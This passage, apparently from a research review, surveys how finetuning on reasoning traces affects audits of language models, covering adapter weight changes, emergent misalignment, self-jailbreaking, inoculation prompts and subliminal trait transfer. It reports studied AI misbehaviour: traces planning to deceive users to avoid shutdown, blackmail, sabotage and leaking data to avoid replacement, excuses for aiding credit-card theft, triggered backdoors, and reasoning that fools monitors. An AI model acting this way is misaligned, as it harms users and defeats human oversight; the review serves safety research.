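A rank-1 change sounds too simple to teach a model when to do something, but its effect depends on the input. Its matrix is the product of two vectors, *b* and *a*, and applying it to an activation *x* gives

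$$\Delta W x = b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The change always adds a multiple of *b*. That multiple is *a* · *x*, which measures how well the activation *x* matches *a*. Suppose *a* is (1, −1). For the activation (3, 1), the match is 3 − 1 = 2, so the change adds 2*b*. For (2, 2) it adds nothing, and for (1, 3) it subtracts 2*b*. The size and sign of the change can therefore vary from token to token.

The adapter in this study contains 448 such changes, one for each of seven matrices in each of 64 layers. Later changes respond to activations that earlier ones have already altered, so together they could implement quite a complicated rule.

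An auditor who averages activation differences over the openings of web pages would see little of a change that usually barely responds to ordinary text, for the same reason that averaging misses a shift confined to a few texts. A change can therefore have minimal rank and still be hard to find.

The adapter makes one kind of interpretation easier, because each of the 448 changes produces a single number at every token. Ward, Riechers and Shai ran the adapter on its training data and had a language model describe the text where each number was large. One change responded consistently to "Wait". The changes were more likely than ordinary neurons to respond to maths symbols, problem instructions, answers and the language of reasoning.

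Some of the 448 numbers responded to particular subjects, including one that responded to position numbers in the names of molecules. When the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 together, they also found features for the formula for the volume of a sphere and for the word "closed" in topology. So this small change carried some information about the subjects of the problems. But the researchers found it using the training data, which an auditor usually doesn't have. And a change that responds to molecules doesn't necessarily make the model write about them.

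Steering was less informative. It had no clear effect until its strength exceeded 50 times the normal activation strength, and the model then mostly backtracked and wrote "Wait". An auditor who relied on steering would probably have learned that the model had been trained to reason, but learned nothing about chemistry.

The rank-1 result is also evidence about what a small change can do, which may differ from what unrestricted trace finetuning does. Ward, Riechers and Shai used rank 1 because they consider the changes in fully finetuned reasoning models too numerous and diffuse to interpret easily. An auditor has to work with whatever kind of finetuning the developer chose.

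### How many weights move

Full finetuning on traces does change most of the weights. The clearest numbers come from studies of reinforcement learning that used supervised finetuning as a comparison. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, and supervised finetuning left only 6% to 15%. (They count methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers as reinforcement learning.)

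Training only the weights that reinforcement learning had changed, with all the others frozen, produced almost exactly the same model as training every weight. In the two cases tested, every weight matched to within 0.0001. Updating the other weights therefore doesn't seem to matter for what these models learned.

Only some of the weights changed, but they were spread fairly evenly over almost all layers and matrices, and the change to each matrix had on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank. An auditor would have no obvious reason to examine one layer more closely than another.

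Mukherjee and colleagues think the number of weights that change depends mainly on whether the training text resembles what the model would write anyway, rather than on whether the method is reinforcement learning or supervised finetuning. When they finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on its own correct solutions, a form of supervised trace finetuning, about 90% of its weights stayed the same. A preference-based method that they class as reinforcement learning left only about 7% unchanged when used on unfamiliar text.

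Training a model on its own correct reasoning attempts may leave a sparse change, while training it on a larger model's reasoning will probably change nearly everything. A comparison between finetunes with and without traces could therefore give different results depending on where the traces came from.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a stricter method and found the same pattern, though with lower numbers for some models:

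| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, on R1's traces | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | Supervised, on maths and code | 0.6% |
| The same model, trained further | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% |
| UniReason 14B | Supervised, on maths | 18.8% |
| Another UniReason 14B from the same base | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% |

Across all their models, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised finetuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. The supervised figures for reasoning models are roughly in line with the 6% to 15% that Mukherjee and colleagues found for supervised finetuning in general. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and thresholds, but it shows no sign that training on traces spreads weight changes unusually widely. None of these studies finetuned the same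 model on the same tasks with and without traces, which would be needed to test the claim.

### Why the unchanged weights can mislead

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Training software usually stores model weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has few digits of precision. Near 1, the stored values are about 0.008 apart, so if training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. Near 0.01, they are about 0.00006 apart, so the same addition changes the stored weight. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough for the small updates to survive rounding.

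Reinforcement learning seems to push many weights slightly, but rounding erases the smallest updates. The training therefore acts on more weights than the final changes suggest. The sparsity is still real for an auditor, because updates lost to rounding aren't in the released model and can't affect what it does.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at where the surviving changes were. A weight matrix has a few strong directions that account for most of its effect. The researchers call the entries that contribute most to these directions principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict. It left the strong directions almost unchanged, while supervised finetuning rotated them much more.

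Principal weights correspond to the strongest directions of the *original* matrix. The auditing method keeps only the strongest directions of the *change*, so its results don't show whether finetuning avoided the principal weights. A change could lie almost entirely along one direction and still avoid all the strong directions of the original matrix.

The location of the changes depends more on the original model than on the training data, which is discouraging for an auditor. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same original by reinforcement learning, with different datasets and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When they scrambled the internal arrangement of two layers in another model without changing its behaviour, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

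An auditor could therefore tell from a map of which weights moved that a model had been through reinforcement learning, but could learn little about whether it was trained on maths or code. Supervised finetuning may not follow the same pattern, and none of these studies tested whether the subject of the training data can be inferred from which weights it changes.

### How little reinforcement learning needs

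Even a change of nearly full rank can depend mostly on one direction, because rank counts every direction that isn't exactly zero, however weak. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines this by splitting the weight change from reinforcement learning into its directions and keeping only the strongest one in each matrix. The researchers then enlarged that part until it was as big as the whole change had been:

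$$\Delta \hat W = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\sigma_1}\;\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Here σ₁ is the strength of the strongest direction, and *u*₁ and *v*₁ are its output and input vectors. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) builds on this approach and reports that the resulting models reason virtually as well as the fully trained ones. Adding further directions made almost no difference.

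The enlargement makes this result harder to interpret. If the strongest direction accounted for only 4% of the change (measured by squared strength), the formula would make it five times as strong as it was in the trained model. So the result shows that one direction per matrix is enough when amplified, but not that the rest of the change was negligible. This may still be useful to an auditor, who can also amplify a direction.

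Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems while allowing only a handful of numbers to change. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the strongest directions of each original matrix and recombines them:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_kP_k)\,V^{\top}$$

*U*, Σ and *V* come from the original matrix, and each *P*ᵢ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*ᵢ, which many matrices share.

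| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised finetuning worked best with at least a million trainable parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs changes 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance.

They suggest that reinforcement learning gives the model a clean signal because it rewards whole attempts, and features that don't affect the reward average out over many attempts. Supervised finetuning shows the model one solution and weights every token equally. This doesn't separate the parts that matter for solving the problem from the rest, so the model has to store names, phrasing and other details along with the method. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier estimate that supervised learning provides information in proportion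 to the number of tokens.

If finetuning on reasoning traces also teaches a model their irrelevant details, its changes should be easier for an auditor to detect. These details reveal the dataset, and a long trace contains more of them than a bare answer. A model trained with reinforcement learning would have learned far fewer.

The entire result of training is 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits, so no audit of that change could extract more than 208 bits about the training data. Picking one subject out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, so an auditor could in principle still identify the subject of the data, but the reward doesn't favor changes that record it.

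TinyLoRA trains only 13 numbers, but the model's matrices share them, so changing a single one can alter weights throughout the model. The resulting change is spread across many weights rather than concentrated in 13 places.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. The same untrained model scores 76% in the table above but 88.2% in another set-up that Morris and colleagues use for harder problems, so much of the gain from 76% to 91% could come from learning to present answers in the expected way. Training 13 numbers still helped in that second set-up, where it raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full finetuning raised it to 55.2%.

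Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in its original training. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen, and with fewer than five they barely improved. All the tests were in maths.

### Why a reasoning skill may leave no topic words

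Auditors identify a narrow finetune by the subject its examples share, but the examples in a broad reasoning dataset share a habit instead. For example, a model might learn from worked problems in chemistry, law and cooking to backtrack whenever two of its results disagree. The words "wait" and "check" would accompany this habit, but an internal sign of disagreement would trigger it, and that sign may not correspond to any word. The backtracking direction in the base Llama model didn't correspond to one.

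Even if the auditor interpreted that change perfectly, they would learn only that the model rechecks its work. The audit wouldn't have failed, because there was no single subject to find.

Finetuning on reasoning traces from a narrow subject also teaches the model that subject. If every trace is about chemistry, supervised finetuning should strengthen both the habit of rechecking and the use of chemistry vocabulary, because it can't separate the two. Brzozowski and colleagues' audits are consistent with this, since the auditor's main failure was missing the reasoning, not the subject.

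To detect the skill itself, an auditor could give the original and finetuned models the same half-finished solution containing a mistake, then compare their next-token probabilities just after the mistake. If "Wait" is much more likely in the finetuned model after the mistake but not after a correct step, the auditor has found a conditional habit that averaging over web pages would probably miss. The auditor doesn't need to know the training data, but does have to guess what kind of habit to look for.

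## How far training spreads in reasoning models

A narrow finetune can change how a model behaves on subjects absent from its training data. If reasoning traces made such changes spread further, the changes in a trace-trained model's behaviour would be more diffuse, regardless of how its activations or weights changed. Two experiments each compared models trained on the same behaviour with and without traces, using questions far from the training data. Traces roughly halved the spread of a bad behaviour in one experiment, but seem to have helped a good behaviour spread in the other. The reasons given in a trace may therefore matter more than whether there is a trace.

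### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow harmful training, when they finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking a few open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having another language model judge the answers.

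Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area it was trained on, but that this took an extra training penalty on changes to its output probabilities. General misbehaviour reached a lower loss and survived perturbations better, so ordinary training tends to produce it even when the data is specific.

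The misbehaviour doesn't spread evenly across prompts, though. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After finetuning, more distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect reverse ordering). They report the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation look slightly stronger, but the pattern held across many layers.

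The same researchers changed the format of datasets while keeping the content the same, for instance by turning bad medical advice into bad medical code. Data in the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the same content written as advice or chat. Adding a reasoning trace also changes an example's format, so if training spreads differently with traces than without them, the difference may come from the format rather than the reasoning.

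### Trained on answers, tested with reasoning

Reasoning models can also become broadly misaligned. In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua, Betley and colleagues finetuned models including Qwen3-32B on harmful examples, including subtly wrong medical advice, with reasoning switched off. They then switched reasoning on for the tests. The results show that a behaviour learned from answers alone can spread into a model's reasoning, but the experiment didn't test the effect of training on traces.

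The researchers found that some traces before bad answers contained open plans to deceive the user, for example to prevent a shutdown. Others gave harmless-sounding justifications, as if the model had convinced itself that a dangerous treatment was safe. A monitor that checked traces for signs of bad intent often missed these justifications because they contained none. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that misleading traces from other reasoning models also often fooled both human readers and text monitors. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations did better.

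Chua's group also trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as Singapore given as the country. The training examples contained no traces and no discussion of the trigger, but at test time the models sometimes mentioned it in their traces. In one trace, the model wrongly suggested that fraud might be acceptable in Singapore.

To check whether the model was just naming whatever looked unusual in the prompt, the researchers added a distractor, the year 2026. Qwen3-32B still mostly named Singapore as the cause, and another copy trained with the year as its trigger mostly named the year. The models' explanations therefore matched, at least roughly, what they had learned. A smaller model trained to reason on DeepSeek R1's traces failed this test, and models trained on the subtler medical data named their triggers less often. An auditor would also need a prompt containing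 the trigger to elicit such an explanation.

### A broad change with a concentrated cause

Broad misbehaviour can depend on very few directions in activation space. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight areas, from health to car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the models before and after finetuning.

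The researchers ran the models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then added each of 1,000 candidates to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour. This left ten features that could make the original model misbehave when added and the finetuned models behave better when subtracted.

The strongest of the ten normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation was enough to distinguish all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o had already learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Under this explanation, strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making wrong answers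 about cars more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

The researchers chose these ten features, out of 2.1 million, for their effect on misbehaviour. One of them ranked only 573rd by how much its activation had risen, so hundreds of features that rose more were left out. A few features caused the misbehaviour, but finetuning may have changed activations much more widely.

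Li, Dai and colleagues also dispute that a single evil character explains the effect. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the harmful answers did not consistently cluster near any training data, unlike the answers of finetuned models. They also extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This raised the medical model's misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing that model's own direction cut them to 1.3%. So an auditor probably can't rely on a universal direction for misalignment, even if each finetune has a compact cause of its own.

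The feature analysis covers GPT-4o, which was trained on answers without reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, rewarding it for wrong answers in four areas. It became misaligned in many of them, especially in a version that had never had safety training. A single-number reward contains too little information to specify a malicious character in any detail, so the researchers suspect that such a character was already in the model and easy to bring out.

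The original o3-mini often called itself ChatGPT in its reasoning traces. After it was trained on wrong answers, it adopted another identity in some traces, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". An auditor who read these traces would learn that something had gone badly wrong, but not what training data had caused it, because the persona could have come from wrong legal advice as easily as from insecure code.

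### Harmless reasoning data can spread too

Training on ordinary maths and science traces can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 harmful requests to several public reasoning models and to the models they were finetuned from. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. One of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, was finetuned on just 1,000 worked problems.

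The models usually still identified a request as harmful, but then produced an excuse for complying. When one model was asked how to steal customers' credit card details, its reasoning suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. The researchers searched s1.1's training data for phrases typical of these excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

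They also tested whether the excuses affected compliance. Whenever a model wrote one, they regenerated that sentence until it was no longer an excuse. An activation-based score for compliance rose by 3.1 after the original sentences but fell by only 0.2 after the replacements. The excuses therefore seem to contribute to compliance, though they accompanied only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

An auditor who tested refusals would notice almost immediately that they had weakened, but would have no reason to connect this with maths training. Yong and Bach had no models trained on the same problems without traces, so their results don't show whether the traces caused the weakening. Plain finetuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and some of the reasoning models had been trained with reinforcement learning only.

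Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison in *When Thinking Backfires*. They finetuned eight models on maths problems with written-out solutions, and the share of harmful replies rose by an average of 5.27 percentage points. When the task was instead to copy parts of the same problem texts, the share hardly changed (−0.05 points), so exposure to maths text wasn't enough to cause the rise. However, copying is a different task from solving, so this doesn't separate the effect of traces from the effect of learning maths.

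Their comparison of two kinds of trace is more informative, because it shows that the kind of reasoning mattered much more than its length. A language model rewrote one set of solutions to take mental shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and another set to remove such shortcuts. The traces were similar in length. Harmful replies rose by about 15 points on average with the shortcuts and by about 2 without them, and in five of the eight models they fell when the shortcuts were removed.

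### When the training data gives reasons

Good behaviour can spread as well, and written reasons seem to help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then finetuned it on several datasets:

| Training data | Reasons in the data | Misaligned actions on the dilemmas |
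|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with Claude declining to misbehave | Little about ethics | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with fuller ethical reasoning | In the visible reply | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | In the visible reply | About 1% |

Surprisingly, 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation helped very little. The advice data was much less like the test, because the user had the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. Yet 3 million tokens of advice data achieved as much as about 85 million tokens of the test-like data.

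Training on the advice data also generalised best to a separate automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on scenarios like the test lowered measured misbehaviour on the test but not on such audits. They consider this risky because the developer loses a warning sign for little real improvement.

None of the datasets in the table contained reasoning traces. The researchers had switched off Claude's extended thinking, and by "reasoning" they mean the explanation the user sees in the reply. In other experiments they trained on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on fictional stories, some of which narrated a character's inner monologue. The stories are also documents rather than reasoning traces, so all of this training counts as plain finetuning.

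The study is therefore good evidence that written reasons affect how far training spreads, but it isn't direct evidence about traces. A trace is an obvious place to put reasons, but a model might learn differently from reasons it works through there than from reasons it gives to a user. The quality of the text also mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without the last step in producing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better.

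Later training can also determine how much of the spread an auditor sees. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less lasting effect with a different model and different documents. Training on stories and articles about misaligned AI made that model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. An auditor who sees only the finished reasoning model could miss what an earlier stage had taught it.

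### The same data with and without traces

The closest match to the question is *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3-32B wrote deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions with its reasoning switched on. The prompt instructed the model to do this as if playing a game. Such an instruction is called an inoculation prompt. It gives the model an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour, which should stop the behaviour from spreading.

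The researchers turned 6,000 of these answers into two datasets, one with the traces and one without, and finetuned DeepSeek-V3.1 three times on each. They asked the resulting models the standard open-ended questions with reasoning switched off. When the prompt included the training instruction, the models trained with traces gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the models trained without them. With other instructions, or none, both kinds of model gave misaligned answers about as often as the original model. The same experiment on Qwen3-32B showed a weaker effect in the same direction.

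Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the traces work like a longer inoculation prompt. If a trace explains that the user wants a wrong answer, training doesn't have to make the model generally dishonest to account for the lie. This is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations:

- The trace-trained models learned to lie after reasoning and then took a test without reasoning. The paper's main finding is that misbehaviour often appears only when a prompt resembles the training data, so these models might have done worse with reasoning switched on.
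- The traces also took up part of the training loss, which may have left the lies themselves with less influence.

In another of their experiments, models trained on wrong answers that Qwen wrote without reasoning gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time. Most of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1% therefore came from using answers written after reasoning, even with the reasoning deleted, which suggests that the traces weren't the largest factor. Those answers may have differed in content, or the empty reasoning markers left in the data may have had an effect.

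Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for good behaviour in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They finetuned two Qwen models on short conversations that followed a written set of principles, with or without a reasoning trace before each reply. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training with traces reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 14% in Qwen3-32B.

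Traces seem to have helped this behaviour spread, at least in Qwen3-32B. As the researchers increased the data towards 80,000 conversations, the trace-trained version approached zero and caught up with models first trained on documents explaining the principles. They report this only for training with traces. But at the standard amount of data, training on the documents and then on conversations without traces worked better than training with traces alone. The documents apparently gave the model the same kind of reasons in another form.

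The two experiments may differ because training spreads further when the reasons in the traces apply more broadly. If a trace justifies lying as part of a game, the reason applies only to that game, so training on the trace should spread less than training on the bare answer. Training should spread more than it does with the bare answer if the model refuses to leak data because self-preservation doesn't justify harm, since that reason applies almost everywhere. This explanation fits Yan and colleagues' finding that the kind of reasoning matters more than its length, but nobody has tested it by training on the same behaviour with both narrow and broad reasons.

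Neither experiment had an auditor try to work out what the models had learned from. Any claim that finetuning on traces makes audits harder or easier by changing how far training spreads is therefore an inference.

### What breadth does to an audit

A broad effect gives an auditor more chances to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a finetuned model gives a bad answer to 5% of all questions. The chance of seeing at least one after 60 random questions is

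$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

If the model misbehaves at the same rate but only on questions about the sea, which make up one in 1,000 questions, the chance that the test catches it falls to about 0.3%. An auditor could then run the same test many times and conclude that the model was fine.

Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip was changed to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Finetuning GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary chat and 20% insecure code had a similar effect. The model seemed well behaved on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them as code.

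Activations can sometimes show a problem before the model's behaviour does. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. But they already knew which feature to watch. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would have to find the relevant feature among the many that had risen. In one trial, though, the toxic persona feature was in the top 100 when the researchers ranked features using only the training data.

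However, an auditor can learn less from a broad effect about which data caused it. Nine sets of wrong answers strengthened the same feature in GPT-4o, so finding that feature does little to narrow down the training data. A model that misbehaves only when fish come up is harder to catch, but an auditor who finds that trigger can more or less infer the training data.

Even when finetuning affects a model broadly, the subject of the training data remains partly detectable. The Activation Difference Lens still picked up financial words in the model trained on risky financial advice. Misbehaviour can also give clues about that data. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

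If bad answers become more common closer to the training data, as the correlation that Li, Dai and colleagues found suggests, an auditor could also ask thousands of varied questions and see where the rate of bad answers peaks. For a trace-trained model, the auditor could do this with reasoning on and again with it off, because the peaks could be in different places. For a model like s1.1, though, the peak might be among requests that call for an excuse, and the auditor would learn very little from that about the 1,000 worked problems that caused the change.

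## Traits passed on through correct and harmless reasoning traces

A model can pick up a behaviour from reasoning traces that contain no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes training text unrelated to the trait. A student model finetuned on that text acquires the trait.

So an auditor can read all the training data and still miss a trait that another auditor finds by examining the model. The effect also occurs with data other than reasoning traces, and the clearest activation audit of such a student was of one trained on number lists.

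### Maths solutions from a misaligned teacher

In the trace version of the experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems. Cloud and colleagues removed the solutions that were wrong or looked suspicious and finetuned a student on the rest. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, the student began giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while control models trained on similar data from aligned teachers did not. Yong and Bach found that ordinary maths traces can weaken a model's refusals, but the control models also learned from maths traces, so the difference presumably came from the teacher.

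Code and lists of numbers from a misaligned teacher had the same effect. Scientific American reports that the researchers had even filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

Later studies of traces mostly use a preference for a certain animal as the trait, instead of misalignment, because it's easier to measure. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it loved a certain animal, then had it reason through school maths problems and common-sense questions. They discarded every trace that led to a wrong answer or contained the animal's name. They then used GPT-4.1 to check for subtler references, and kept a trace only if GPT-4.1 put the chance that it contained one below one in 100 million.

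The filters kept 13,840 of the 15,000 maths solutions written by the owl-loving teacher, compared with 13,857 from a neutral teacher. They therefore detected almost nothing suspicious in the owl-loving teacher's solutions, and most of the rejected solutions were probably just wrong.

The students still picked up the preferences, on average more strongly from the common-sense traces than from the maths traces. But the preference showed mainly when the test question asked for reasoning before the answer. When the researchers asked for a favourite animal in a single word, the students seldom named the teacher's. An auditor who tests a trace-trained model only with short questions could easily miss a trait like this.

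Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on five models and included number lists for comparison. They measured the probability that a student's answer began with the teacher's favourite animal. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points, averaged over several animals and over the course of training:

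| Student | Traces, animal-loving teacher | Traces, neutral teacher | Numbers, animal-loving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | −0.8 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.3 | 0.0 | +9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +13.3 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Average | +3.3 | −0.2 | +3.0 |

The average increase for traces comes mostly from Gemma, and the increases for the two larger Qwen models are within the margin of error. Traces passed on more of the trait than numbers did in Gemma but much less in Qwen2.5-7B, so neither format generally passes on more. The students in these tests also answered without reasoning first. If Egan and colleagues are right about when the trait appears, the figures for traces are probably too low.

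The maths scores of the animal-loving teachers' students also rose by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for the neutral teachers' students. A developer who checked only these scores would conclude that the finetuning had worked.

### Why imitation can bring a trait along

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher and takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's output, the step can't move the student further from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

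Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and finetuning then moves the teacher to θ₀ + *d*, where *d* is small. On some input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Jd*. The matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d$$

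where η is the size of the step. To see whether this points towards the teacher, take the dot product with *d*:

$$d \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Because a squared length can't be negative, the step moves the student some way towards the teacher unless *Jd* is zero, meaning that the teacher's finetuning had no effect on its output for this input. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that lowered some loss, say on insecure code, the student's step tends to lower that loss too, even though the student never sees any insecure code.

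A toy model with two weights shows why it matters that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Both weights begin at 0. The model's output on maths problems is the sum of the two weights, and its preference for owls is the first weight. Finetuning moves the teacher's weights to (2, 1), so its maths output is 3. Training a student only to match this output raises both of its weights equally, which also increases its preference for owls. A different model might store its preference for owls in a third weight that doesn't affect its maths output. That model could learn to match the teacher's maths output with no change in its preference for owls.

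The theorem holds only under strict conditions. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it covers a single step from the shared starting weights and doesn't guarantee that later steps will continue in the same direction. The teacher also has to stay close to the starting weights. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers over many steps. Real finetuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so the theorem gives a reason to expect transfer but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

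It also does not directly cover the animal experiments, where the teacher is usually the original model with an extra prompt and has exactly the same weights as the student.

### A concentrated change

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple explanation for how a student picks up a trait that a prompt gave its teacher. The researchers found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it prefer the animal. When the researchers replaced the student's activations along that vector with the original model's, more than half of the learned preference disappeared. They got similar results with code and paraphrased text, but did not test reasoning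 traces.

The weight changes can be concentrated too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that at ranks below 64, the strongest direction in each adapter matrix was enough to recover most of the effect. For students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt also recovered most of it. So training data that shows no sign of a trait can still produce a concentrated change, whether measured in activation directions, weights or token positions.

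The effect is also fragile. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The best LoRA rank differed between animals, and the effect vanished with full finetuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer from full finetuning in three models, and none from plain gradient descent, though other researchers report that plain gradient descent can work with careful tuning. The theorem doesn't require LoRA or a particular optimizer, so it can't fully explain the effect. These results come from students trained on number lists, and it isn't clear that the effect would be equally fragile in students trained on reasoning traces.

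### Which tokens carry the trait

If a few tokens carried the trait, a data auditor could look for them. One early proposal was token entanglement, where raising the probability of one token, such as a certain number, also raises that of an unrelated one, such as "owl". *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) demonstrates a similar effect. Training a student to give more probability to the tokens most similar to a target token raised the target's own probability from about 0.00007 to as much as 0.13, while boosting random tokens had no effect. But the paper doesn't claim that entanglement is the main carrier of preferences.

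Schrodi and colleagues found that students still picked up preferences after the entangled tokens were removed from the data. They traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different preferences would have written different next tokens. Nief and colleagues report that leaving these tokens out of the training loss eliminates the effect. In a hypothetical maths trace, a divergence token might be a "so" where a cat-loving teacher would have written "then". A reader has no reason to stop at such a word, and can't recognise it as a divergence token without knowing what the other teacher would have written.

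It may be impossible to list the suspicious tokens in advance, even for one model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on random numbers without using a teacher model. By leaving selected numbers out of the loss, they could change which animal a model named as its favourite. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed or data order.

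### Between model families

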